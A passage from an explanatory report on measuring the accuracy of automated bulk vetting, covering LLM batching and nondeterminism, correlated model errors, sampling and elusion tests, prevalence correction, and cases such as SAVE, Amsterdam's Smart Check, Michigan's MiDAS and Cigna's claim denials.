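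Comparisons with older methods can mislead when people filter only one system's results. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026), a case study of legal document review, reported 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision for a generative AI tool, against 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision for an older machine learning process. Reviewers had filtered only the older process's results. With the same human step applied to both, the difference essentially disappeared.

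### Records that share a request

When one request contains several people's files, the model's answer about one person can depend on the others. The model writes its twelfth answer, for example, from text that includes all the other files and its first eleven answers.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured the effect of grouping by shuffling the same 2,000 items into different groups of 25. It tested five small open-weight models on three tasks: spotting harmful comments, marking short school answers and rating reviews. One model marked a pupil's answer correct when the answer was presented alone, partly correct in two of the groups and correct in a third, with high confidence each time.

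Reshuffling changed 11% to 22% of the decisions on the comments and the school answers. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instructions, had much less effect. Larger open-weight models did better, but 6% to 15% of their decisions still changed. Only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed on the reviews, where the right answer was usually obvious.

Overall accuracy barely moved because the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. This explains why other researchers have found grouping harmless. A study by Pipal and colleagues, which Xie and Alanwar cite, found that groups of 25 to 100 cut the cost by more than 80% and accuracy by less than two points. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested two older models and found that sending one text at a time was not the most accurate method in more than half of the set-ups. These are good reasons for a researcher to group texts when estimating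 how many have some feature, but an agency is in a different position because it acts on each answer separately.

Xie and Alanwar explain the size of the effect by supposing that each item has a score, which its neighbours push up or down a little. Only items near the threshold change sides. If D is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the grouping, and h is the distance from the average score to the threshold in standard deviations, the share of decisions that change is roughly

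√(2D) / π × e^(−h²/2)

If D is 10% and the run flags half of all records (h = 0), about 14% of decisions change. If it flags only 1% of records (h = 2.33), about 0.9% change. Half of those changes remove a flag, so nearly half of the flagged people would not have been flagged if the software had shuffled the file differently. The formula assumes bell-shaped scores and an equally strong effect on every record, so these figures only indicate what could happen in a real run.

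Grouping records can change commercial models' decisions too. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) found that grouping changed between 1.3% and 14% of GPT-5-mini's decisions, depending on the literature review. In one review, grouping improved the overall score even though it switched 101 papers from "exclude" to "include" and only 29 of those switches were right.

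Repeating the run with different shuffles and taking a majority vote helps only to a limited extent. The majority of 15 random groupings still differed from the answer for the item alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. Xie and Alanwar recommend sending each ambiguous item in its own request with a cached prefix, which means the server stores its processing of the shared instructions and reuses it. Caching recovers most of the saving from grouping items.

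### Why the same record can get different answers

Sending each record alone does not guarantee a repeatable answer. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. On most services, the same request can produce different replies even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token.

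The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but producing each token takes an enormous number of additions.

To save time, a server processes requests from many customers together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. That order can change the last digit of a result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one comes first, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word. The answer about Ruth can therefore depend on how busy the server was, even though the request contained no other customer's text.

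Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* set out this explanation in September 2025. Many engineers had attributed the varying outputs to the unpredictable order in which parts of a processor finish their work. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

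The lab then rewrote the arithmetic routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. The new routines are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the normal routines, 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the server software SGLang adopted the method with a slowdown of about 34%.

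Services seldom use this remedy. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that it is mostly confined to debugging and verification because it reduces speed. The remedy must also cover more than group size. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that cached text can change an answer even when the server handles one request at a time, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors matter as well.

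The effect on a one-word label is probably small. Only 0.8% of the Feynman replies took the less common continuation at the first split, and a short answer has few places to split. A model that writes out long reasoning before its label has many more. An agency can measure the effect by running a few thousand records twice and counting the answers that change. Random variation matters most in continuous vetting, where it acts like an independent error and flags different people each month. A repeatable system avoids this variation, but it makes the same mistakes every month.

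### When the model changes during a run

A run over hundreds of thousands of files may take days, and a programme of monthly runs lasts years. Hilbig warns that a commercial model can behave differently after an update even if its name stays the same. Files processed on Thursday may then be assessed slightly differently from those processed on Tuesday, and a jump in flags may result from the update rather than any change among the claimants.

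The agency should request a fixed, dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and record which version handled each file. It can also send the model the same few hundred files at the start of each day and compare the answers. If the answers shift by more than the usual random variation, staff should stop the run and repeat the affected part.

The agency can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines, where nobody else can update it. This also keeps case notes in the building. Little accuracy is lost, since the best commercial model for each of Hilbig's tasks beat the best local one by only 0.015 on average. Gemma 4 26B took about seven minutes to classify 500 texts on a laptop, so 400,000 similar texts would take a manageable four days or so.

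### A second model as a check

Some agencies may want a second company's model to confirm each flag. This would be an excellent safeguard if the two models made unrelated mistakes. In the earlier example of 10 million records, if each model wrongly flagged 0.5% of people at random, the second would repeat only about 250 of the first's 49,975 wrong flags.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

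The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the roughly 0.3% who would get none if 20 employers chose independently.

The 60% figure can't be applied directly to flags. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often the second is wrong when the first is. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides a better measure. Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences related to each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For k models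 with an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

which comes to 2.18 for the nine models. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%.

If the same correlation held for wrong flags, a second model would repeat about 39% of the first one's errors, confirming some 19,700 of the 49,975 wrong flags instead of 250. Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time, so the correlation could well be different for rare flags. Removing 60% of the wrong flags is still useful if the second model doesn't also reject too many correct ones, but a caseworker may wrongly take the two models' agreement as near proof.

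Newer and larger panels have the same weakness. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems and found that every model failed the same 17, or 5.2%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

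Combining checks that work differently catches more errors. *Theoria* (2026) compared a step-by-step method of verifying reasoning with two models that judged each solution as a whole. At least one of the three made an error on 15 problems, but all three failed together on only two of them. The test was small, but passport data also helped Missouri's voter checks because it was a different kind of evidence. In the heating allowance run, a second model may well misread a caseworker's note the same way the first did. The council tax register is a more useful check because it can show whether the claimant still lives at the address.

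## Measuring accuracy on flagged and unflagged records

An agency that adds a second model or the council tax register to its check still has to find out how often the result is right. Reviewing the flagged records measures precision but not recall, because it doesn't show how many people the check missed. In the example of 10 million records, reviewers who worked through all 54,725 flags would confirm 4,750 of them, a precision of 8.7%. Precision would be the same whether the check had missed 250 people or 25,000, but recall would be 95% in the first case and 16% in the second.

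The false positive rate is easier to estimate when the condition is rare. It depends on how many unflagged people lack the condition, and nearly all of them do. The 49,975 wrong flags are therefore about 0.5% of the people without the condition in both cases.

Complaints and appeals are a poor substitute for checking records. Suppose the agency stops payments to everyone it flags, one in ten of the wrongly flagged people appeals, and four in five of those appeals succeed. The agency would record about 4,000 wrongful flags, or 8% of the true number. People who didn't appeal may have lost their papers, moved house or assumed that the agency was right. Some groups are also less used to arguing with officials, so a low number of complaints from a group doesn't mean that the check is accurate for that group.

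The success rate of appeals can overstate the error rate among flagged records, because people with good evidence are more likely to appeal. The 93% success rate in West Bengal may not hold for the voters who never appealed. Complaints also rarely reveal mistakes in people's favour.

### A sampling plan

The agency needs two random samples, one of flagged records and one of unflagged records, and it should draw both before it acts on any flag. Once payments stop, people whose records were flagged start sending in documents, so reviewers would have evidence for the flagged sample that they lack for the unflagged one.

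A simple random sample of flags may include too few from a rule that produces few flags. Suppose one rule produced 50,000 of the 54,725 flags and another produced 4,725. A sample of 1,000 would include only about 86 from the second rule. The agency can instead stratify, which means drawing a fixed number from each category, such as 500 from each rule. If reviewers confirm 30 of the 500 flags from the first rule (6%) and 185 of the 500 from the second (37%), the agency learns that the second rule is about six times as precise as the first. It could not see this difference from the overall precision of 8.7%.

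Recovering the overall precision requires weighting each sampled record by the number of records it represents, which is 100 for the first rule and 9.45 for the second. Pooling the results without weights (215 confirmed out of 1,000) would give a precision of 21.5%, more than double the true figure. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used software to find pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports, applies this weighting to its human-checked records.

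The agency should also stratify by data source and by group, such as sex or nationality, but it can't sample every combination. Five rules, four data sources and six groups make 120 combinations, and 100 records from each would mean 12,000 reviews. It is usually enough to set a minimum number of records for each rule, each source and each group separately.

Reviewers should not know which records the system flagged, because they would probably look harder for problems in those. The agency can mix the two samples, remove the flags, scores and reasons, and hand out the files in random order. Reviewers also need evidence the system didn't use, or they will repeat its mistakes.

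Reviewers make mistakes too, and these matter most in the unflagged sample. A reviewer who wrongly sees the condition in one record in 200 would find about 15 false cases in 3,000 unflagged records, which would imply about 50,000 missed cases in the whole file. A second reviewer should therefore judge every record that the first marks as a case, mixed in with some that the first cleared, without knowing the first reviewer's answer or the system's. Some records will stay unresolved, so the agency should report its results as a range that covers both possibilities for them, as in the Denton County figures.

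### The elusion test

Lawyers use an elusion test to check unflagged documents. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from a collection of a million emails, and it often uses software or search terms to decide which ones to read. The other side naturally suspects that the search missed something. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents (the null set) and count the relevant ones. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from a professional body for legal document specialists, explains that the test has become popular partly because measuring recall directly takes a very large sample when relevant documents are rare.

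One such test took place in a patent dispute over fans worn around the neck. The law firm Sidley says the two sides were so divided over emails that the court appointed a special master, who worked with them on an order requiring elusion testing. Deal Genius, the company that had to search again, found two more relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 null-set documents, according to the decision on FindLaw. That is a rate of 0.08%, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.26%.

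Finding no missed cases in a sample of unflagged records doesn't prove that there are none. If q is the share of unflagged records that are missed cases, the chance that n random records contain none is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on q at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. An agency that checks 3,000 unflagged records and finds no missed cases can therefore say only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. In ten million unflagged records, that still allows up to about 10,000 missed cases.

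For a rare condition, this is a very weak result. The check in the example found 4,750 people, so if it could have missed almost 10,000 more, the agency knows only that recall is at least 32%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the agency would need to review about 56,000 unflagged records and find no cases. It would probably find some even if the check had missed only 250 people, because a sample of that size would typically include one or two of them.

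Recall also depends on how many cases the check found, which the elusion test doesn't measure. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewing an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already classified. The agency would make the same mistake if it treated all 54,725 flags as cases found, and would announce a recall of at least 85% instead of at least 32%.

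The agency can find missed cases by reviewing fewer records if it samples where those cases are likely to be. Suppose 100,000 records fell just short of the threshold, and 200 of the 250 missed cases are among them. A sample of 3,000 of these records would contain about six missed cases, while 3,000 drawn from all unflagged records would most likely contain none. The agency still needs to sample some of the other unflagged records, because a kind of case that nobody thought of may get a very low score.

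### Correcting a raw flag rate

If an agency already has good estimates of recall and the false positive rate, it can work backwards from the number of flags to the number of people with the condition. The share of records flagged, or raw flag rate, is made up of right flags and wrong ones:

raw flag rate = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Here p, r and f are again prevalence, recall and the false positive rate. Solving for p gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

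p = (raw flag rate − f) / (r − f)

In the ten-million-record example the raw flag rate is 0.54725%. Subtracting 0.5% leaves 0.04725%, and dividing by 0.945 gives 0.05%, or 5,000 people, which is correct.

If the agency assumes a false positive rate of 0.48% when the true rate is 0.5%, the formula gives 0.071%, or about 7,100 people, which is 42% too many. If it assumes 0.55%, the answer is minus 291 people. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists among the formula's limitations that the estimate is negative whenever the raw rate is below the assumed false positive rate. The estimate is this sensitive because nine flags in ten are wrong, so the formula subtracts one number from another of nearly the same size, and a small error in either is large relative to the difference. To estimate the 0.5% false positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points, the agency would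 have to test the check on about 478,000 records of people known not to have the condition.

*Counting the Uncounted* faced the same difficulty, with a condition that affects about one record in a thousand. It applied the formula only to records that a first filter had picked out, 78% of which had the condition according to human reviewers. This gives a sound count within that group but leaves out any records with the condition that the filter missed.

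The formula works better for common conditions, but a small test can still leave the result very uncertain. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs that people had also judged, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94. If it then labelled 10% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be 8.1%. But three errors in 94 are consistent with a false positive rate from about 1% to 9%, so the true share could be from 1% to 10%. The paper recalculates the result 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates to account for this uncertainty, and acknowledges assuming that GPT-5.4's error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

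Low recall causes the opposite error, making the flagged rate lower than the true rate. If a checker with 20% recall and no false alarms flags 10% of records, the true rate is 50%. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checked conversations handled by automated transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the fault patterns. It flagged nothing in one batch, and the paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a checker is uninformative. That is right if the checker catches some kinds of fault and misses others entirely, which seems more likely. But if it reliably catches a fifth of all cases, finding none in 10,000 records would put prevalence below about 0.15%.

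### Combining a checked sample with machine labels

The Rogan–Gladen formula usually relies on error rates from an earlier test. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proposed an alternative in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, in which people check a random sample of the same records that the machine labelled. For an average, the method comes down to one line, which *PERRY* (2025) also sets out:

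estimate = average machine label for all records + average of (human label − machine label) in the checked sample

For example, a search for heating allowance recipients who have left the region could code each file as 1 for "moved" and 0 for "not moved". In this example, the language model labels 6.4% of the 400,000 files as moved. Staff check a random 2,000 files, of which the model labelled 120 as moved. They find that 40 of those labels are wrong and that the model missed 10 people who had moved, so the correct count is 90. The correction is (90 − 120) / 2,000, or −1.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimated share who have moved to 4.9%, with a 95% margin of about plus or minus 0.7 points.

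Without the model, staff would have estimated 4.5% from their sample, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. The machine labels show that the sample, by chance, contained slightly fewer likely movers than the whole file, and the method adjusts for that. To get the same precision without the model, staff would have had to check about 1,500 more records.

Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how the model works or how accurate it is, but their method requires a random sample of the same records, with correct human labels. The sample must contain enough cases for the margin to be reliable. The model must not have been trained on the sample, or it will look more accurate there than it really is. An agency that needs the same labels for training and measurement can split them, and *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to do this that wastes less data than setting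 half aside.

Poor machine labels can make the estimate worse than one based on the human sample alone. In the ten-million-record example, where most flags are wrong, the margin would be about three times as wide as if the agency had ignored the machine. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the machine labels by a number, λ, calculated from the data. If the labels are useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human sample. In the example, λ would be about 0.09, and the machine labels would narrow the margin by only 4%. For conditions this rare, reviewing separate samples of flagged records and near misses is a better use of reviewers' time.

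Researchers often test these methods on much easier problems. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), for instance, compares six estimators in simulations at prevalences from 10% to 90%. The lowest of these is 200 times the prevalence in the example. Like the formula for double voting, the method estimates only a total and can't identify individuals.

### What SAVE's accuracy rate measures

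The official accuracy rate for SAVE, the federal citizenship check, is not the share of people it classifies correctly. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the rate fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and that the Department of Homeland Security had cut its target from 99% to 97%. It said the change meant thousands of citizens were being flagged as noncitizens. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the rate. One per cent of the 60 million voter checks would be 600,000 people, but by March 2026 SAVE had flagged only about 25,000 as potential noncitizens.

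The rate covers manual checks and comes from data that U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) gave to Congress. When SAVE can't confirm someone's status automatically, it prompts the agency that asked to request a manual check, in which a USCIS employee called a status verifier searches several databases. *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, explains how USCIS measured the accuracy of these checks. Each month, officials took a random sample of about 385 responses, repeated the verifiers' steps and counted how often they reached the same answer. In 2015 they did so 99.16% of the time, against a target of 98.4%. They found 38 errors that year, about what that rate implies for 12 samples of that size. In 30 of the 38, the verifier had failed to report a status that the person held.

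If USCIS still uses this method, a fall from 99% to 98% means about 90 errors in a year's sample instead of 45. The agency told Congress that cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced employees. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who wants SAVE to have more data, called 98% pretty good for a government programme. It may well be a good score for staff who have to reconcile several conflicting databases.

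SAVE's accuracy rate is a poor guide to how many citizens it wrongly flags, because most checks never reach a verifier. GAO counted 86.6 million checks between the 2012 and 2016 fiscal years. SAVE prompted agencies to request a manual check in 14.1 million of them, and agencies didn't do so in 8.5 million. Only about 5.7 million, or 6.5% of all checks, went on to a verifier. Some agencies had good reasons to stop, for example because the applicant had withdrawn. But if an agency stopped at a wrong first answer, the error could not affect the accuracy rate.

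The rate also measures only agreement with the government's own records, which may be wrong. Officials tested whether verifiers had correctly reported the status on record, so a response based on an out-of-date record would normally count as accurate. USCIS told Congress that common errors involve people who became citizens as children through a parent and never updated their records, and this test will miss many of those errors. USCIS checks the automatic stage in a similar way, by comparing 64 responses a month with the source databases, but according to GAO it did not track the result as an official performance measure.

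Even a true accuracy rate for all voters would be little help in judging the flags. If all 2,724 of the Texas flags had been wrong and every other voter had been a citizen, SAVE would still have been right about 99.98% of the roll. Travis County now says that the state's Department of Public Safety had already verified the citizenship of 65 of its 97 flagged voters, up from the 11 it had confirmed at first. If the department's records are right, at least two-thirds of the county's flags were wrong.

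In April 2026, the US privacy campaign group EPIC (2026) objected that the housing department had used GAO's report to claim that SAVE has a 1% error rate. EPIC is right that the figure applied only to the verifiers' manual research. The figure also predates SAVE's extension to people born in the US, which DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements “SAVE” Program* (2025) describes.

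USCIS has already measured wrongful flags in E-Verify, its system for checking whether new employees may work. Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics* describes an evaluation by Westat, an outside research firm, which reported how often the system wrongly issued a first warning and how accurate its final rejections were. The Washington Times reports that the government now puts wrongful E-Verify flags at fewer than 2 in 1,000. A U.S. House bill would require regular tests of SAVE for accuracy and bias, with an annual summary to Congress. Such tests would be much more informative if they checked a sample of flagged voters against passports and naturalisation certificates, and not only against SAVE's own sources.

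### Comparing groups

An agency can make the same measurements separately for men and women, or for citizens and migrants. It has to decide which rates to compare, since a check can look fair by one rate and unfair by another. Suppose a check has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% in two groups of 100,000 people, but the condition it looks for is four times as common in the first group.

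| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Right flags | 3,200 | 800 |
| Wrong flags | 1,920 | 1,980 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Precision | 62.5% | 28.8% |

An entitled person is equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either group. But a flag on someone in group B is much less likely to be correct, so members of that group could say that officials suspect them on weaker evidence.

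The agency could raise precision in group B to 62.5% by cutting wrong flags to 480, if it lost no correct ones. But that would lower the false positive rate in group B to 0.48%, and entitled people in group A would be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B. The agency can't reach 62.5% precision in group B while keeping the false positive rate there at 2%, because that would take 3,300 correct flags and only 1,000 people in the group have the condition.

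When prevalence differs between two groups, they can have equal precision and equal false positive rates only if their recall differs by a specific amount. In this example, the agency could match group B's figures by finding only 776 of the 4,000 cases in group A, a recall of 19%. Few agencies would accept losing more than 2,400 correct flags to achieve this, so in practice they have to choose which rate to equalise. If a flag leads straight to a suspended payment, the false positive rate matters most, because it is the chance that an entitled person's payment is wrongly suspended.

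The difference in prevalence may itself be wrong. If investigators have looked harder at group A for years, they will have found more cases there, and the records will make the condition look more common in that group than it is. Blind review of random samples from both groups avoids this bias, which is the main reason to include unflagged people in the comparison.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam made a serious attempt to meet these standards with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. It screened new applications rather than existing records, so it was not batch vetting, but the city had to measure errors in the same way. The experiment began in 2021, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of a reporting project on the system.

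Until then, caseworkers had decided which applications to investigate. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, Smart Check used 15 data points on the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. Developers trained it on past applications to learn which features were associated with those that had required further investigation. In *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the consultant Mark identifies the model as an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input.

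When the model flagged an application, an enforcement officer first checked whether it deserved investigation, a second officer investigated it, and an employee of the income department made the final decision. Staff also had instructions and training meant to stop them from trusting the model too much. Unflagged applications went to ordinary caseworkers, who could still refer them for investigation.

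Mark reports that the model was biased against migrants and men in tests, although its inputs included no sensitive characteristics. This can happen because facts such as housing and past benefits differ between groups, and because the model learned from caseworkers' earlier choices. The city responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. For example, if staff had investigated 40% of migrants and 20% of other applicants, reweighting could make both groups look as if staff had investigated 30%. The city then reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that the model was better than staff at picking applications to investigate.

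The city tried Smart Check on live applications from April to July 2023. The Rainforest Journalism Fund says some biases remained, including one against women. According to Mark, the model had gone from disadvantaging migrants and men to disadvantaging Dutch nationals and women. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the system with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city found it neither fair nor effective. Amsterdam abandoned it, and its end date in the register is September 2023.

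The reversal may have occurred because reweighting corrects for patterns in old applications, and later applicants may differ. It may also be due to chance, since a three-month pilot produces few flags for each group. If a model had a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes and screened 800 entitled men and 800 entitled women, a gap of three percentage points or more would appear about one time in 20. But the city had promised a fairer and more accurate system, and the live results supported neither claim.

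Amsterdam was probably right to stop Smart Check, but stopping it did not make the process fair. Caseworkers again choose which applications to investigate, and the city's own analysis had found their decisions less equal than the model's in testing. Amsterdam could apply the same test to caseworkers by having people who don't know their decisions judge a random sample of investigated and uninvestigated applications. The journalists could examine the model because the city released several versions of it, and data on its decisions, after a public records request. The city's register now marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists equal treatment and effectiveness among its advantages.

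## Human review of flagged records

Amsterdam had an enforcement officer check every application that Smart Check flagged, and most agencies that vet people in bulk promise something similar. An agency can truthfully say that a person reviewed every flag whether each review took 30 minutes or 20 seconds. In the example of 10 million records, the check flags 54,725 people. Reviewing them for 30 minutes each takes about 27,400 hours, or 18 years' work for one reviewer who spends 1,500 hours a year on cases. At 20 seconds each, it takes about 300 hours, or about ten weeks' work for the same reviewer.

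### How a backlog shortens review

Suppose the agency has six reviewers. At 30 minutes per flag they would need three years, but the minister has promised results in three months, which leaves two and a half minutes per flag. Their manager asks every Monday why the queue is still so long, which is enough to make them skim without being ordered to. The quickest way to shorten the queue is to agree with the system, because reviewers often have to give a written reason only when they reject a flag.

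The agency can deal with this more honestly in three ways. It can flag fewer people. The strict threshold in the same example produces about 8,500 flags, which six reviewers could examine properly in under six months, but it misses 1,250 more cases. The agency can also bring in more staff, though finishing all 54,725 flags in three months would take 73 people. Or it can release flags at the pace reviewers can handle, about 1,500 a month for a team of six, and leave everyone else alone until their turn comes. A flag released this way may be a year or two old when a reviewer opens it, so the system should recheck the record first.

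A quick first review also helps, if it can only clear people. Suppose a clerk spends two minutes on each flag and either rejects it or passes it on for the half-hour review. If she rejects four in five of the wrong flags and none of the right ones, about 14,700 flags remain. Total review time falls from 27,400 hours to about 9,200, a year's work for six people. In practice she will reject some right flags too, so someone should check a sample of her rejections.

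Full review would also cost only about £820,000 at £30 an hour. If each of the 4,750 correct flags saves £3,000, as in the threshold example, the run saves over £14 million before the cost of review, even though nine flags in ten are wrong. An agency that hires too few reviewers probably does so because trained people are hard to find quickly, or because the savings go into somebody else's budget.

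### What makes a review real

Reviewers need evidence beyond the flag, such as the April pay that cleared Ruth Hallam, with enough time to read it and training to understand it. They also need the authority to reject a flag on their own judgement. They must not be penalised for doing so, whether through extra paperwork, a worse productivity score or blame if the person later turns out to be guilty.

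Meeting one of these conditions doesn't make up for missing another. The officers in West Bengal who signed thousands of notices a day had full legal authority to refuse but no time to use it.

Even a reviewer with time and authority may defer to the system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two opposite tendencies. Automation bias means following a system's recommendation even when available information shows it is wrong. It can lead people to act on a wrong flag (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion means ignoring a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the advice is better than one's own judgement. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found more automation bias in complex tasks and under time pressure, and less when people had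 to answer to others for their decisions.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. In many cases, MiDAS issued the finding without human review. In others, it opened the case and passed it to an investigator. The agency later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

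| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts, including one by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from a first, partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 85% figure is better because it covers far more cases.

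The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators prevented many wrong findings, but it doesn't measure how many, because cases weren't assigned to them at random. The ones they received may have been stronger from the start.

Even when an investigator had been involved, 44% of the findings were reversed. An interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains much of this. In 72% of the reversals up to that point, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first seven weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging spreads the $6,000 over all 13 weeks, at $462 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming to be unemployed. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who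 accepted the averaging would confirm the mistaken finding however carefully he read the file.

According to the agency, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. The 85% is therefore the share of computer-made fraud findings that were reversed, not the share of people who were entitled to all the money they received. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency overturned 43,928 findings in all, about 70% of those it reviewed, and set aside $20.8 million for refunds.

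Appeals had caught little of this. Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period went through an appeal, or about 7% of the total.

### Cigna's batches of denials

A doctor signed every denial at the American health insurer Cigna, but it is disputed whether the doctors meaningfully reviewed the claims. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses that justify it. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Every month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many denials they had handled.

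Cigna (2023) disputes this account, saying that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that nobody goes without care because it takes place after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim. In a longer reply, Cigna added that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks and only matches codes, without any algorithm or artificial intelligence. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* (Becker's) reports that, according to the company, a doctor individually reviews the mismatched claims, in groups of no more than 50.

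Much of Cigna's reply is about the automated check rather than the doctors' review. A system can pay 94% of claims correctly while doctors sign off on the rest without reading them. Cigna's best point is that code matching is simple. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, comparing the two codes may be enough to decide the claim without opening the patient's file. But in that case the insurer should tell patients that the test isn't covered for the diagnosis on the bill. The letters said instead that the test was not medically necessary, and they were signed by a doctor who, according to former employees, had not seen the patient's records.

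A reviewer who opens a patient's records can still wrongly reject a claim by looking for the wrong thing in them. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor looked at his records and upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled the test necessary seven months after he had it.

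No published figure shows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. The number of appeals can't be used to work it out, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. ProPublica reports that the head of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna and cited a figure of about 80% for appealed denials that were overturned, but she treated it only as a possible guide to appeals in Cigna's commercial plans.

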